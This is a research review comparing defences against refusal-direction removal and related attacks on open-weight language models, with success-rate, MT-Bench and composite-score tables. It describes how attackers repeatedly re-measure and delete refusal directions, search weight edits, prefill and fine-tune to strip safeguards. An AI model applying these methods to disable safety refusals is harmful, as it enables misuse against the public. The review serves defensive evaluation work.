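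Muhamed and colleagues tried three linear edits of this kind on Llama-3-8B. After they recomputed the direction, removal succeeded on 68% of requests with a 60-degree rotation, 86% with an edit that sends harmful activations towards random targets, and 92% with the linear decoy described under DDO. On the undefended model, the success rate under the same automated judge was 73% in one test and 80% in another, so two of the three edits gave no protection. Even with the rotation tuned separately for each of seven models, removal succeeded 56 to 79% of the time on four of them, and the other three no longer produced coherent text.

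### Why a second round can succeed

DDO's decoy is nonlinear, so the equation above doesn't apply to it. In the earlier DDO example, a second measurement can still get past the decoy because the first round left a later layer with a difference of (1.72, −0.69) between harmful and harmless requests, mostly along the refusal direction.

If the attacker measures that layer again with the first deletion still in place, the difference in means is (1.72, −0.69). This is the difference that kept the model refusing after the first round. Deleting this second direction makes the means equal, and the decoy can't interfere because the signal that triggers it is gone.

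Refusals can still survive several rounds if later layers keep writing the signal along new directions, or if the model uses a distinction that averages don't capture. Each deletion also removes something else the model may need, so a defence could succeed by forcing the attacker to damage the model before its refusals disappear. The overlap bound for DDO doesn't determine how many rounds that would take, because it covers one fixed set of measured differences and every round changes them.

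### Three general safety methods

The comparison includes three methods that developers can use against many kinds of attack. None of them deletes the refusal direction during training.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Circuit Breakers, also called Representation Rerouting. The method trains the model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to the original model's, which interrupts a harmful answer, and to keep its activations on ordinary text close to the originals.

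Latent adversarial training (LAT) is the method from the ReFAT comparison that trains against worst-case changes to the activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a version that chooses these changes to elicit particular harmful answers.

RepBend, from *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), trains a low-rank adapter with two losses. One pushes activations away from those of unsafe text, and the other keeps them close to those of safe text.

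### Three attackers, three rankings

These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B:

| Defence | One measurement | Worst of eight rounds | Edit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 73% | 88.7% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% |
| LAT | 6.8% | not tested | 82.3% |
| DDO, main version | 1.8% | not reported | 18.0% |
| DDO, eight readers | 0.1% | 65% | 22.7% |

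The middle column uses one automated judge and the others average three, so the rates are best compared within a column.

All of these defences look strong when the attacker measures only once, but repeated measurement raised attack success to at least 58% against every defence tested this way. Circuit Breakers did no better than the undefended model. The eight rounds of measurement take about 15 to 20 minutes in total on a single graphics processor.

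The differences among RepBend, ReFAT and DDO in the middle column are small. If the test used 100 requests, each rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The attack is deterministic and gave identical directions in three runs, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing so few requests.

The paper's abstract gives figures of 65% and 18% for DDO without making clear that they come from different versions. The 18% comes from the main version, which has one decoy neuron per layer, and the 65% from a version with eight, each reading a slightly different direction. Muhamed and colleagues designed the eight-neuron version for repeated measurement, but attack success against it jumped from 29% in the fourth round to 65% in the fifth. Eight neurons may not produce eight strong decoys, since even four produced decoys of very uneven strength in the earlier test.

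The 75% for Circuit Breakers may be too high. Before any attack, the judge used in the eight-round test marked 32% of the model's responses to harmful requests as harmful, compared with 2% for the undefended model. The average across all three judges, also without an attack, was only 11.3%. If these figures cover the same requests, the other two judges must have averaged about 1%, close to the 1.2% that Zou and colleagues reported. Circuit Breakers is meant to break off harmful answers, and this judge may have mistaken the broken text for harmful content. Scoring the eight rounds with all three judges would show how much of the 75% is real.

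The edit search produced a third ranking. It almost never succeeded against RepBend, but it defeated ReFAT and LAT nearly as often as it defeated the undefended model. DDO fell in between, slightly ahead of Circuit Breakers. Repeating the search with different random seeds changed its results by about 3 points, so the large gaps are probably real, at least on this model.

Muhamed and colleagues also built a version of DDO with extra protective edits in matrices that the search doesn't change. Its attack success rate was 58.7%, compared with 22.3% for the same model without the extra edits.

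### Success rates beside answer quality

A broken model gives few harmful answers, so Muhamed and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, after each round. Each cell below gives attack success, followed by the MT-Bench score out of 10:

| Round | No defence | Circuit Breakers | ReFAT | RepBend | DDO, eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 2%, 7.89 | 32%, 7.73 | 0%, 7.37 | 0%, 7.69 | 6%, 7.67 |
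| 1 | 73%, 7.47 | 0%, 5.40 | 3%, 2.46 | 4%, 4.00 | 0%, 7.96 |
| 2 | 64%, 7.23 | 32%, 7.19 | 1%, 2.72 | 20%, 8.29 | 10%, 7.36 |
| 3 | 47%, 6.79 | 75%, 7.11 | 1%, 3.17 | 21%, 8.20 | 28%, 7.09 |
| 5 | 63%, 6.21 | 69%, 6.53 | 5%, 4.40 | 43%, 7.33 | 65%, 6.17 |
| 7 | 69%, 6.16 | 63%, 6.29 | 60%, 3.46 | 58%, 6.62 | 49%, 6.03 |
| 8 | 59%, 6.02 | 65%, 5.90 | 46%, 4.01 | 42%, 6.17 | 53%, 5.82 |

ReFAT's MT-Bench score fell from 7.37 to 2.46 after one round, so its 3% attack success at that point is poor evidence that it was still refusing. When attack success peaked at 60%, it scored only 3.46. An attacker might have little use for a model that scores this low, although MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions and doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers are.

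RepBend and Circuit Breakers also scored badly after the first round, then recovered after the second. The paper doesn't explain how deleting more directions could repair a model. But the pattern casts doubt on the low success rates after one measurement, because every defence in this table except DDO had damaged answers at that point.

ReFAT may have collapsed partly because Llama-3-8B's harmless activations aren't near zero along the refusal direction, which is why Yu and colleagues avoided plain deletion on that model. In a small Gemma model, harmless activations were noticeably closer to zero. But the undefended Llama lost only 0.4 points in the first round, so this can't be the whole reason. Training may have moved the harmless activations further from zero, but Muhamed and colleagues didn't check this.

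The damage might also explain why ReFAT resisted standard removal but failed against the edit search, which can choose a gentler edit that removes refusals while the model still works. Muhamed and colleagues did not run MT-Bench after the search, but they marked results where the winning edit shifted the model's outputs on harmless prompts by a KL divergence above 0.3. The ReFAT and LAT results are unmarked, so the search defeated both defences without changing those outputs much. The eight-reader DDO result is marked, so its 22.7% may come from a damaged model.

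A fairer summary of the eight rounds counts only the attacks that leave the model useful. Muhamed and colleagues define a measure of this kind. With $A(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ and $U(a)$ for the quality of the attacked model, it is the highest success rate among attacks that keep quality at or above a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_\tau = \max_{a:\;U(a)\,\ge\,\tau} A(a)$$

Applying it to all eight rounds gives these results:

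| Minimum MT-Bench score | No defence | Circuit Breakers | ReFAT | RepBend | DDO, eight readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 73% | 75% | no attack qualifies | 43% | 28% |
| 6.5 | 73% | 75% | no attack qualifies | 58% | 29% |
| 6.0 | 73% | 75% | no attack qualifies | 58% | 65% |
| None | 73% | 75% | 60% | 58% | 65% |

DDO has a clear lead over RepBend if the attacker wants a model that scores at least 6.5, but no lead if 6.0 is enough. An unattacked Llama scores 7.89, so accepting 6.0 would mean losing nearly two points. ReFAT does best by this measure, but only against this way of deleting the direction. The edit search suggests that ReFAT's refusals can be removed with much less damage to the model.

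Some defences also make the model less useful before any attack. The undefended model answered 94.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but the ReFAT model answered 60.4% and the LAT model only 20.8%. RepBend and Circuit Breakers answered more than 95%. In an extreme case, Muhamed and colleagues rescaled the output scores of a few opening words, such as "I" and "Sure". This cut attack success after the refusal signal was removed to 0.7%, but the model answered only 8% of the harmless requests and scored 1.72 on MT-Bench.

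### Does training spread refusal more widely?

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend beat DDO in the edit search because training can spread refusal over many parameters, while a local edit is easier to find and undo. The two defences do differ greatly in scale, since the main version of DDO changes only nine neurons in Llama-3-8B.

Training alone can't explain the results, though. ReFAT and LAT are also trained defences, and the search succeeded against them more than 80% of the time. Circuit Breakers did slightly worse than DDO. Two other trained methods, Triplet and Triplet-Adv, move the activations of harmful requests towards those of refusals. Attack success was 0% against Triplet and 30% against Triplet-Adv, but both results carry the mark for damaged outputs. RepBend was therefore the only one of the six trained defences that beat DDO without such damage.

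The target of the training loss may matter more than the number of parameters trained. RepBend, Circuit Breakers and the Triplet methods apply their losses directly to the activations of harmful requests or harmful text. ReFAT and LAT instead perturb the activations and apply the loss to the model's answers. If RepBend has moved the model away from the states that produce harmful text, the model may still struggle to write such text after its refusals are removed. It hasn't lost the ability altogether, because after the seventh round of measurement it gave harmful answers to 58% of requests and still scored 6.62 on MT-Bench.

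There is also some direct evidence that training can concentrate refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the ordinary chat model, one trained with LAT, and one trained against disturbances to its input vectors. They took the differences between each model's activations for paired harmful and harmless requests. The two largest components accounted for about 74% of the variance in these differences for the LAT model, 54% for the chat model and 49% for the third.

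Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests. The LAT model still refused 16.9%, the chat model 20.4% and the third model 38.1%. The LAT model resisted the removal of directions measured on the other models better than the removal of its own, so a test using only the other models' directions would have overstated its robustness. Removing the LAT model's direction also reduced refusals the most in all three models, which supports their view that LAT gives refusal a cleaner and more compact representation.

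LAT and the ordinary chat model differ by only 3.5 percentage points, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence that LAT made refusals easier to remove is weak. The evidence that LAT did worse than training on disturbed inputs is stronger. The study covers one older model and mainly one layer.

These measurements are of directions in the activations, but Muhamed and colleagues' explanation is about parameters, and a model could store refusal in many weights that all write along the same direction. To test the explanation, researchers could undo RepBend's changes to one group of weights at a time. If refusal is spread over the parameters, undoing any one group should remove little of the protection. If undoing a single group makes the model easy to attack, something else must explain RepBend's success.

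### Results on other models

Muhamed and colleagues ran the eight rounds and the edit search for these comparisons only on Llama-3-8B. On five other models, they compared the defences after standard removal alone:

| Model | No defence | Circuit Breakers | LAT | ReFAT | RepBend | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 0% | 8.4% | 24.8% | 8.0% |
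| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 0% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 4.2% | 57.6% | 81.0% | 0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 59.2% | 52.9% | 13.3% | 2.0% |

The trained defences look much less reliable here than on Llama. Circuit Breakers gave almost no protection on Gemma, and RepBend gave very little on Mistral. LAT's zeros on Yi and Qwen3 came from models that were already broken before any attack. They scored 1.00 and 2.35 on MT-Bench, respectively, and answered almost none of the harmless requests that sound dangerous.

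The comparison somewhat favours DDO. For Llama, the researchers used defended models that others had released. For these five models, they trained the rival defences themselves and tried three to five settings for each, whereas DDO had 30 trials per model. RepBend may not have had enough effect on Mistral, because the trained model's MT-Bench score and its rate of answering harmless requests are identical to the undefended model's. Doubling the training for the weakest results brought little or no improvement in most cases, so more careful tuning might help more than longer training.

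Without results for the other two attackers, it is also unclear whether RepBend's success against the edit search extends beyond Llama. The low attack success rates against DDO on the five models have the same limitation. On Llama, the eight-reader version stopped almost all attacks after the attacker measured once, but 65% succeeded after five measurements.

### Other attackers who adapt

The defence Russinovich tested worked better against attackers who measure again. Once refusals are gone, the defended model answers hazardous requests with convincing but flawed instructions. He tried five variants of refusal removal, each recomputed on the defended model. On Qwen3-14B, 91 to 96% of the answers in his validation tests still contained a fatal flaw.

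He then tested an attacker who wants to delete the model's tendency to give flawed decoy answers and knows which answers are decoys. Deleting the best direction this attacker found improved the result by at most about 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1, over deleting a random direction. Rephrasing the requests helped only a little, since 84% of the answers to new wordings were still decoys, compared with 94% for the requests used in training. These tests suggest that an adaptive attacker doesn't always succeed, although this defence protects the correct information rather than the refusals.

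Newer attacks use several directions at once or match the whole distribution of harmless activations rather than only its average. According to Brugere and colleagues, an earlier study found that an attack using several directions broke Circuit Breakers where removing one standard direction had failed. Their own benchmark runs this kind of attack against INSEP, ART, AMRA, ReFAT, Circuit Breakers, LAT and Booster (a defence against harmful fine-tuning). DDO has also been tested against the deletion of several directions. In the work that Brugere and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tried whole-distribution attacks only on undefended models.

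## How the defences compare in a common test

The original papers on these defences share too few attacks, models and measures to show which defence works best. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the original tests of five defences against refusal removal: AMRA, ART, DeepRefusal, Extended Refusal and ReFAT. Each study used one kind of removal on at most five models, and none compared its method with any of the other four. Only the Extended Refusal study scored answers for coherence. Nearly all the papers that introduced new attacks tested them only on undefended models, so they add little to the comparison.

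Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences against five attacks on eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the defences target refusal removal: AMRA, ART, ReFAT and their own INSEP. The other three are Circuit Breakers, LAT and Booster. Booster trains a model so that harmful changes to its weights have less effect. Its original study tested it only against fine-tuning attacks, but Brugere and colleagues included it in case the protection extended to refusal removal. They left out DeepRefusal, although it has public code and did fairly well in Coalson and Hong's independent test.

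These are the five attacks:

- Ordinary removal deletes the difference in means.
- Affine editing removes the same direction but adds an offset based on the harmless average.
- Local removal deletes a set of directions fitted to different groups of harmful requests.
- The automated edit search tries 200 edits to the weights.
- Prefilling supplies an opening that agrees to help.

The researchers trained each defence three times on each model. They ran the first three attacks on each trained copy with three different samples of prompts, and the other two attacks once, which gives 33 harm measurements for each defence on each model. A defence can look good because of a lucky training run or because the attacker drew uninformative prompts, and the repeats make it possible to tell which. None of the earlier studies they surveyed varied both the training run and the prompt sample.

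### The composite score

A classifier gives each answer to a harmful request a harm score from 0 to 1. Further measures record the share of answers that are coherent, the share that directly address the question, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and accuracy on MMLU. The composite score multiplies safety, behaviour and retained knowledge:

$$\text{composite} = (1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\,\text{directness},\,1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\,\frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

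Because the middle factor takes the worst of three measures, a model can't make up for incoherent answers by refusing fewer harmless requests.

AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B shows why the extra factors matter. Its harm scores under the five attacks were 0.046, 0.041, 0.064, 0.048 and 0.117, which average 0.063. The undefended model averaged 0.504 and INSEP 0.075, so AMRA looks like the safest choice. But only 53.8% of its answers were coherent and 52.7% direct, and it refused 33% of harmless requests. Its MMLU accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 78.2% for the undefended model, a ratio of 0.848. The composite is therefore

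$$(1-0.063)\times 0.527\times 0.848 = 0.419$$

INSEP scored 0.865. The undefended model scored (1 − 0.504) × 0.949 = 0.471, so by this measure AMRA was worse than no defence. AMRA's results also varied widely across its three copies (standard error 0.197), presumably because each copy had different random aliases.

LAT on Llama-3.2-1B is a more extreme case. Its harm score was at most 0.004 under every attack, but it refused 86.8% of harmless requests and scored 30.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its composite score was 0.087. On six of the eight models, at least one other defence had a lower average harm score than INSEP, but each of those defences left the model much less coherent, much less direct or much less likely to answer harmless requests.

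A model that gives evasive answers might still comply if pressed, so the researchers followed up 163 such answers from a Llama-3.2-1B model trained with ART. They either asked the model to continue or repeated the harmful request. None of the follow-ups produced a harmful answer, and 159 produced the same evasion word for word. The evasions were safe, but a model that responds this way is a poor assistant.

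The composite gives the same score, 0.5, to a model with a harm score of 0.5 and no other faults and to a harmless model that answers only half of all questions properly. A developer worried about help with weapons would not treat those two as equal. The published results also give one set of quality scores for each defence rather than one for each attack, so readers can't use them to identify a model that works well until someone edits it, as ReFAT's Llama-3-8B did before repeated measurement began.

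### Average and worst-case rankings

The composite can use the average harm over the five attacks or the harm from whichever attack works best on that model. The second version is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Defence | Average harm | Composite with average harm | Composite with worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
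| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

AMRA's figures cover seven models, because Phi-4 combines matrices that AMRA needs to edit separately.

INSEP led by a wide margin on both measures. Booster's average harm score was almost the same as with no defence, so its protection against fine-tuning barely carried over to this test. Every other defence scored below the undefended model on at least two base models.

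LAT's results worsened the most when the attacker could choose which attack to use. On Qwen2.5-7B, its harm score was 0.002 under prefilling but 0.862 under the edit search, and its composite score fell from 0.533 to 0.114. The edit search was the strongest attack on all eight undefended models, but against INSEP it was among the weakest on average.

INSEP's lead over the best rival varied by model, from 0.015 on Mistral-7B to 0.264 on Qwen3-14B, and five different defences took second place. Mistral was also the only model on which INSEP lost a ranking. Under the worst attack, Circuit Breakers scored 0.581 and INSEP scored 0.559. But only 62% of Circuit Breakers' answers were coherent, and its results varied enough between training runs that the gap means little. INSEP was weaker on Mistral than on the other models, with harm scores of 0.231 to 0.373.

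Small differences between single harm scores deserve little weight. INSEP's harm score under the edit search on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.171 in this benchmark, but 0.076 when the researchers retrained it with the same settings to study its parts.

### How far the test favours INSEP

Brugere and colleagues designed both the test and INSEP, the defence that won it. One of the five attacks is prefilling, which INSEP trains against directly. They state that no rival has an equivalent component, although they note in their appendix that ART also trains on harmful openings. The ranking changes very little when prefilling is excluded from the score. INSEP then averages 0.789 and ART comes second with 0.540, though ART moves slightly ahead on Mistral.

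That check doesn't remove all of INSEP's advantage, because training against prefilling also helped INSEP resist removal of the refusal signal. When the researchers added the same training term to ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B, its harm score under prefilling fell from 0.532 to 0.199, but they don't report whether this version also resisted removal better.

A more serious concern is that INSEP trains on the same four prompt collections that the attacks use. The attacks estimate directions from harmful requests in AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench and harmless instructions in Alpaca, and INSEP's loss shrinks the difference that the attacker then measures. ReFAT and Booster also trained on BeaverTails, but their losses don't target that difference. INSEP did withstand a direction estimated from other prompts, but the researchers tested this only on Llama-3.2-1B. Repeating the benchmark with prompts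 from other collections on all eight models would show how much of INSEP's lead depends on the overlap.

Training settings may have lowered the scores of some rival defences. The researchers trained ART as a low-rank adapter and acknowledge that its published learning rate, meant for updating all the weights, is too low for an adapter. They found a better rate for two models but kept the published one for the other six, so ART's average probably understates how well it can perform. LAT's published settings disturb activations as late as layer 30, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. LAT's collapse on that model is therefore weak evidence of how it performs on the larger models it was built for.

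To see what better settings could achieve, the researchers tried 100 configurations each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the highest harm score that any of the five attacks reached against the best configuration:

| Defence | Default composite | Best composite found | Highest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 | 0.055 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.459 | 0.763 | 0.824 |
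| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.025 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.446 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.713 |

INSEP stayed first, but the order of the other defences depends heavily on tuning. With tuning, AMRA went from last in the main ranking to the strongest alternative to INSEP for a defender most concerned about the worst attack. Its harm scores were very low, and 83% of its answers were direct. The tuned Circuit Breakers withstood four attacks but failed against ordinary removal, the simplest attack. The search scored configurations partly on harm under affine editing and prefilling, but not under the other attacks, so it did not penalise this failure.

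The search criterion missed the same problem in INSEP. The configuration that scored best on it had a harm score of 0.308 after ordinary removal, about six times the score with the default settings. All of these results come from single training runs.

### Why other papers report different results

In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, Circuit Breakers nearly stopped removal on Llama-3-8B, but in the INSEP benchmark by Brugere and colleagues, it made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-7B. The results for ReFAT conflict just as much. The table gives both studies' results for ordinary removal, first without the defence and then with it. Muhamed and colleagues report the share of requests that the model answered after the attack, and Brugere and colleagues report harm scores.

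| Model family | Circuit Breakers, Muhamed and colleagues | Circuit Breakers, Brugere and colleagues | ReFAT, Muhamed and colleagues | ReFAT, Brugere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 85.1% → 1.1% | 0.452 → 0.100 | 85.1% → 4.4% | 0.452 → 0.637 |
| Qwen | 90.7% → 77.6% | 0.801 → 0.797 | 90.7% → 8.4% | 0.801 → 0.734 |
| Gemma | 66.5% → 65.0% | 0.121 → 0.123 | 66.5% → 7.4% | 0.121 → 0.570 |
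| Mistral | 86.3% → 35.2% | 0.720 → 0.010 | 86.3% → 57.6% | 0.720 → 0.588 |

Only the Mistral rows compare models of the same size. The others compare Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, and Gemma 2 9B with Gemma 2 2B.

The two studies mostly agree on Circuit Breakers when results are grouped by model family. The defence helped on Llama and did little on Qwen or Gemma. Ordinary removal barely worked on the undefended Gemma 2 2B, but the edit search did, and Circuit Breakers lowered the resulting harm score only from 0.847 to 0.833. The original study covered only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so this difference between families could easily have gone unnoticed.

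Circuit Breakers seems to have failed on Qwen2.5-7B partly because the training was too weak. With the published settings, the defended model matched the undefended one almost exactly in coherence, directness, over-refusal and MMLU, and its harm scores were close under most attacks, so the training had apparently hardly changed it. With the stronger settings from the search, four of the five attacks failed. Ordinary removal still worked, so weak training doesn't fully explain the failure.

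ReFAT's results differ between studies even within the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so model family can't explain the disagreement. Several other differences between the studies probably contribute. On Mistral, the results roughly agree that ReFAT helps only a little.

Muhamed and colleagues used a released ReFAT checkpoint for Llama and tuned their own versions for the other families to resist ordinary removal. Brugere and colleagues wrote their own implementation from the paper and ran it with the published settings. Searching over settings improved its results only modestly, which suggests the problem lies elsewhere in the implementation, perhaps in the training data. They chose BeaverTails for the refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, their ReFAT model had a harm score of 0.528 under prefilling, compared with 0.101 for the undefended model. Prefilling doesn't delete any direction, so the training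 seems to have weakened the model's ordinary refusals.

The attacks also differ in how much they damage the model. Muhamed and colleagues' standard removal deletes a separate direction at every layer, regardless of the effect on the model's answers. It left the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B barely usable, so few of its answers were harmful. Brugere and colleagues' attacker picks the direction that best removes refusals while changing harmless answers least. The edit search in Muhamed and colleagues' study also looks for edits that do little damage, and it defeated the same ReFAT model. The two studies therefore agree that an attacker who limits damage to the model can defeat ReFAT.

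Scoring matters less than these differences. A harm score gives partial credit to half-helpful answers, while a success rate counts each answer as either harmful or not. But undefended Qwen models look about equally vulnerable on both scales, so scoring can't explain the gap between 8.4% and 0.734. The most direct way to settle the remaining questions would be to run both sets of attacks on the released Llama-3-8B checkpoints, since the INSEP benchmark doesn't include that model.

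### Attackers who are willing to train

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of their rankings, but they ran one test of it on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 training steps, these were the harm scores, alongside those from the most damaging of the four refusal-removal attacks (which leaves out prefilling):

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning | Worst removal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0.705 | 0.286 |
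| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| None | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004 |

No defence made much difference against fine-tuning, and four of the seven ended above the undefended model, including Booster, which its designers built for this attack. The researchers give this lack of difference as a reason to exclude fine-tuning from the evaluation, but it may be the paper's most important result for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

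Adding fine-tuning as a sixth attack would remove most of the differences between the scores on this model. If the quality scores stayed the same, INSEP's worst-case composite would fall from 0.780 to (1 − 0.717) × 0.913 = 0.258, and Circuit Breakers would fall from 0.644 to 0.266, slightly above INSEP. The undefended model would stay at 0.158, because the edit search already lowers its score more than fine-tuning does.

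The test uses only one length of training, so it can't show whether a defence slows an attacker down. A defence that held for 50 steps and failed by 100 would look useless. Measuring harm after 10, 25 and 50 steps would reveal such a delay. The test also covers only one small model, and some defences may do better on larger ones. Kuo and colleagues compared defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including the fine-tuning defences Booster, Vaccine and RepNoise. They found the combination of TAR and ART the most robust of those compared against fine-tuning and refusal removal together. The INSEP benchmark doesn't test TAR.

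An attacker who fine-tunes a model needs harmful example answers, enough memory to compute gradients and some idea of how to do the training. An automated edit search requires much less skill, so a defence that stops the search but not the training still excludes many would-be attackers. But one person can spend an afternoon fine-tuning a defended model and publish it for everyone else to download. Muhamed and colleagues cite an audit that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour on public sites, with tens of millions of downloads.
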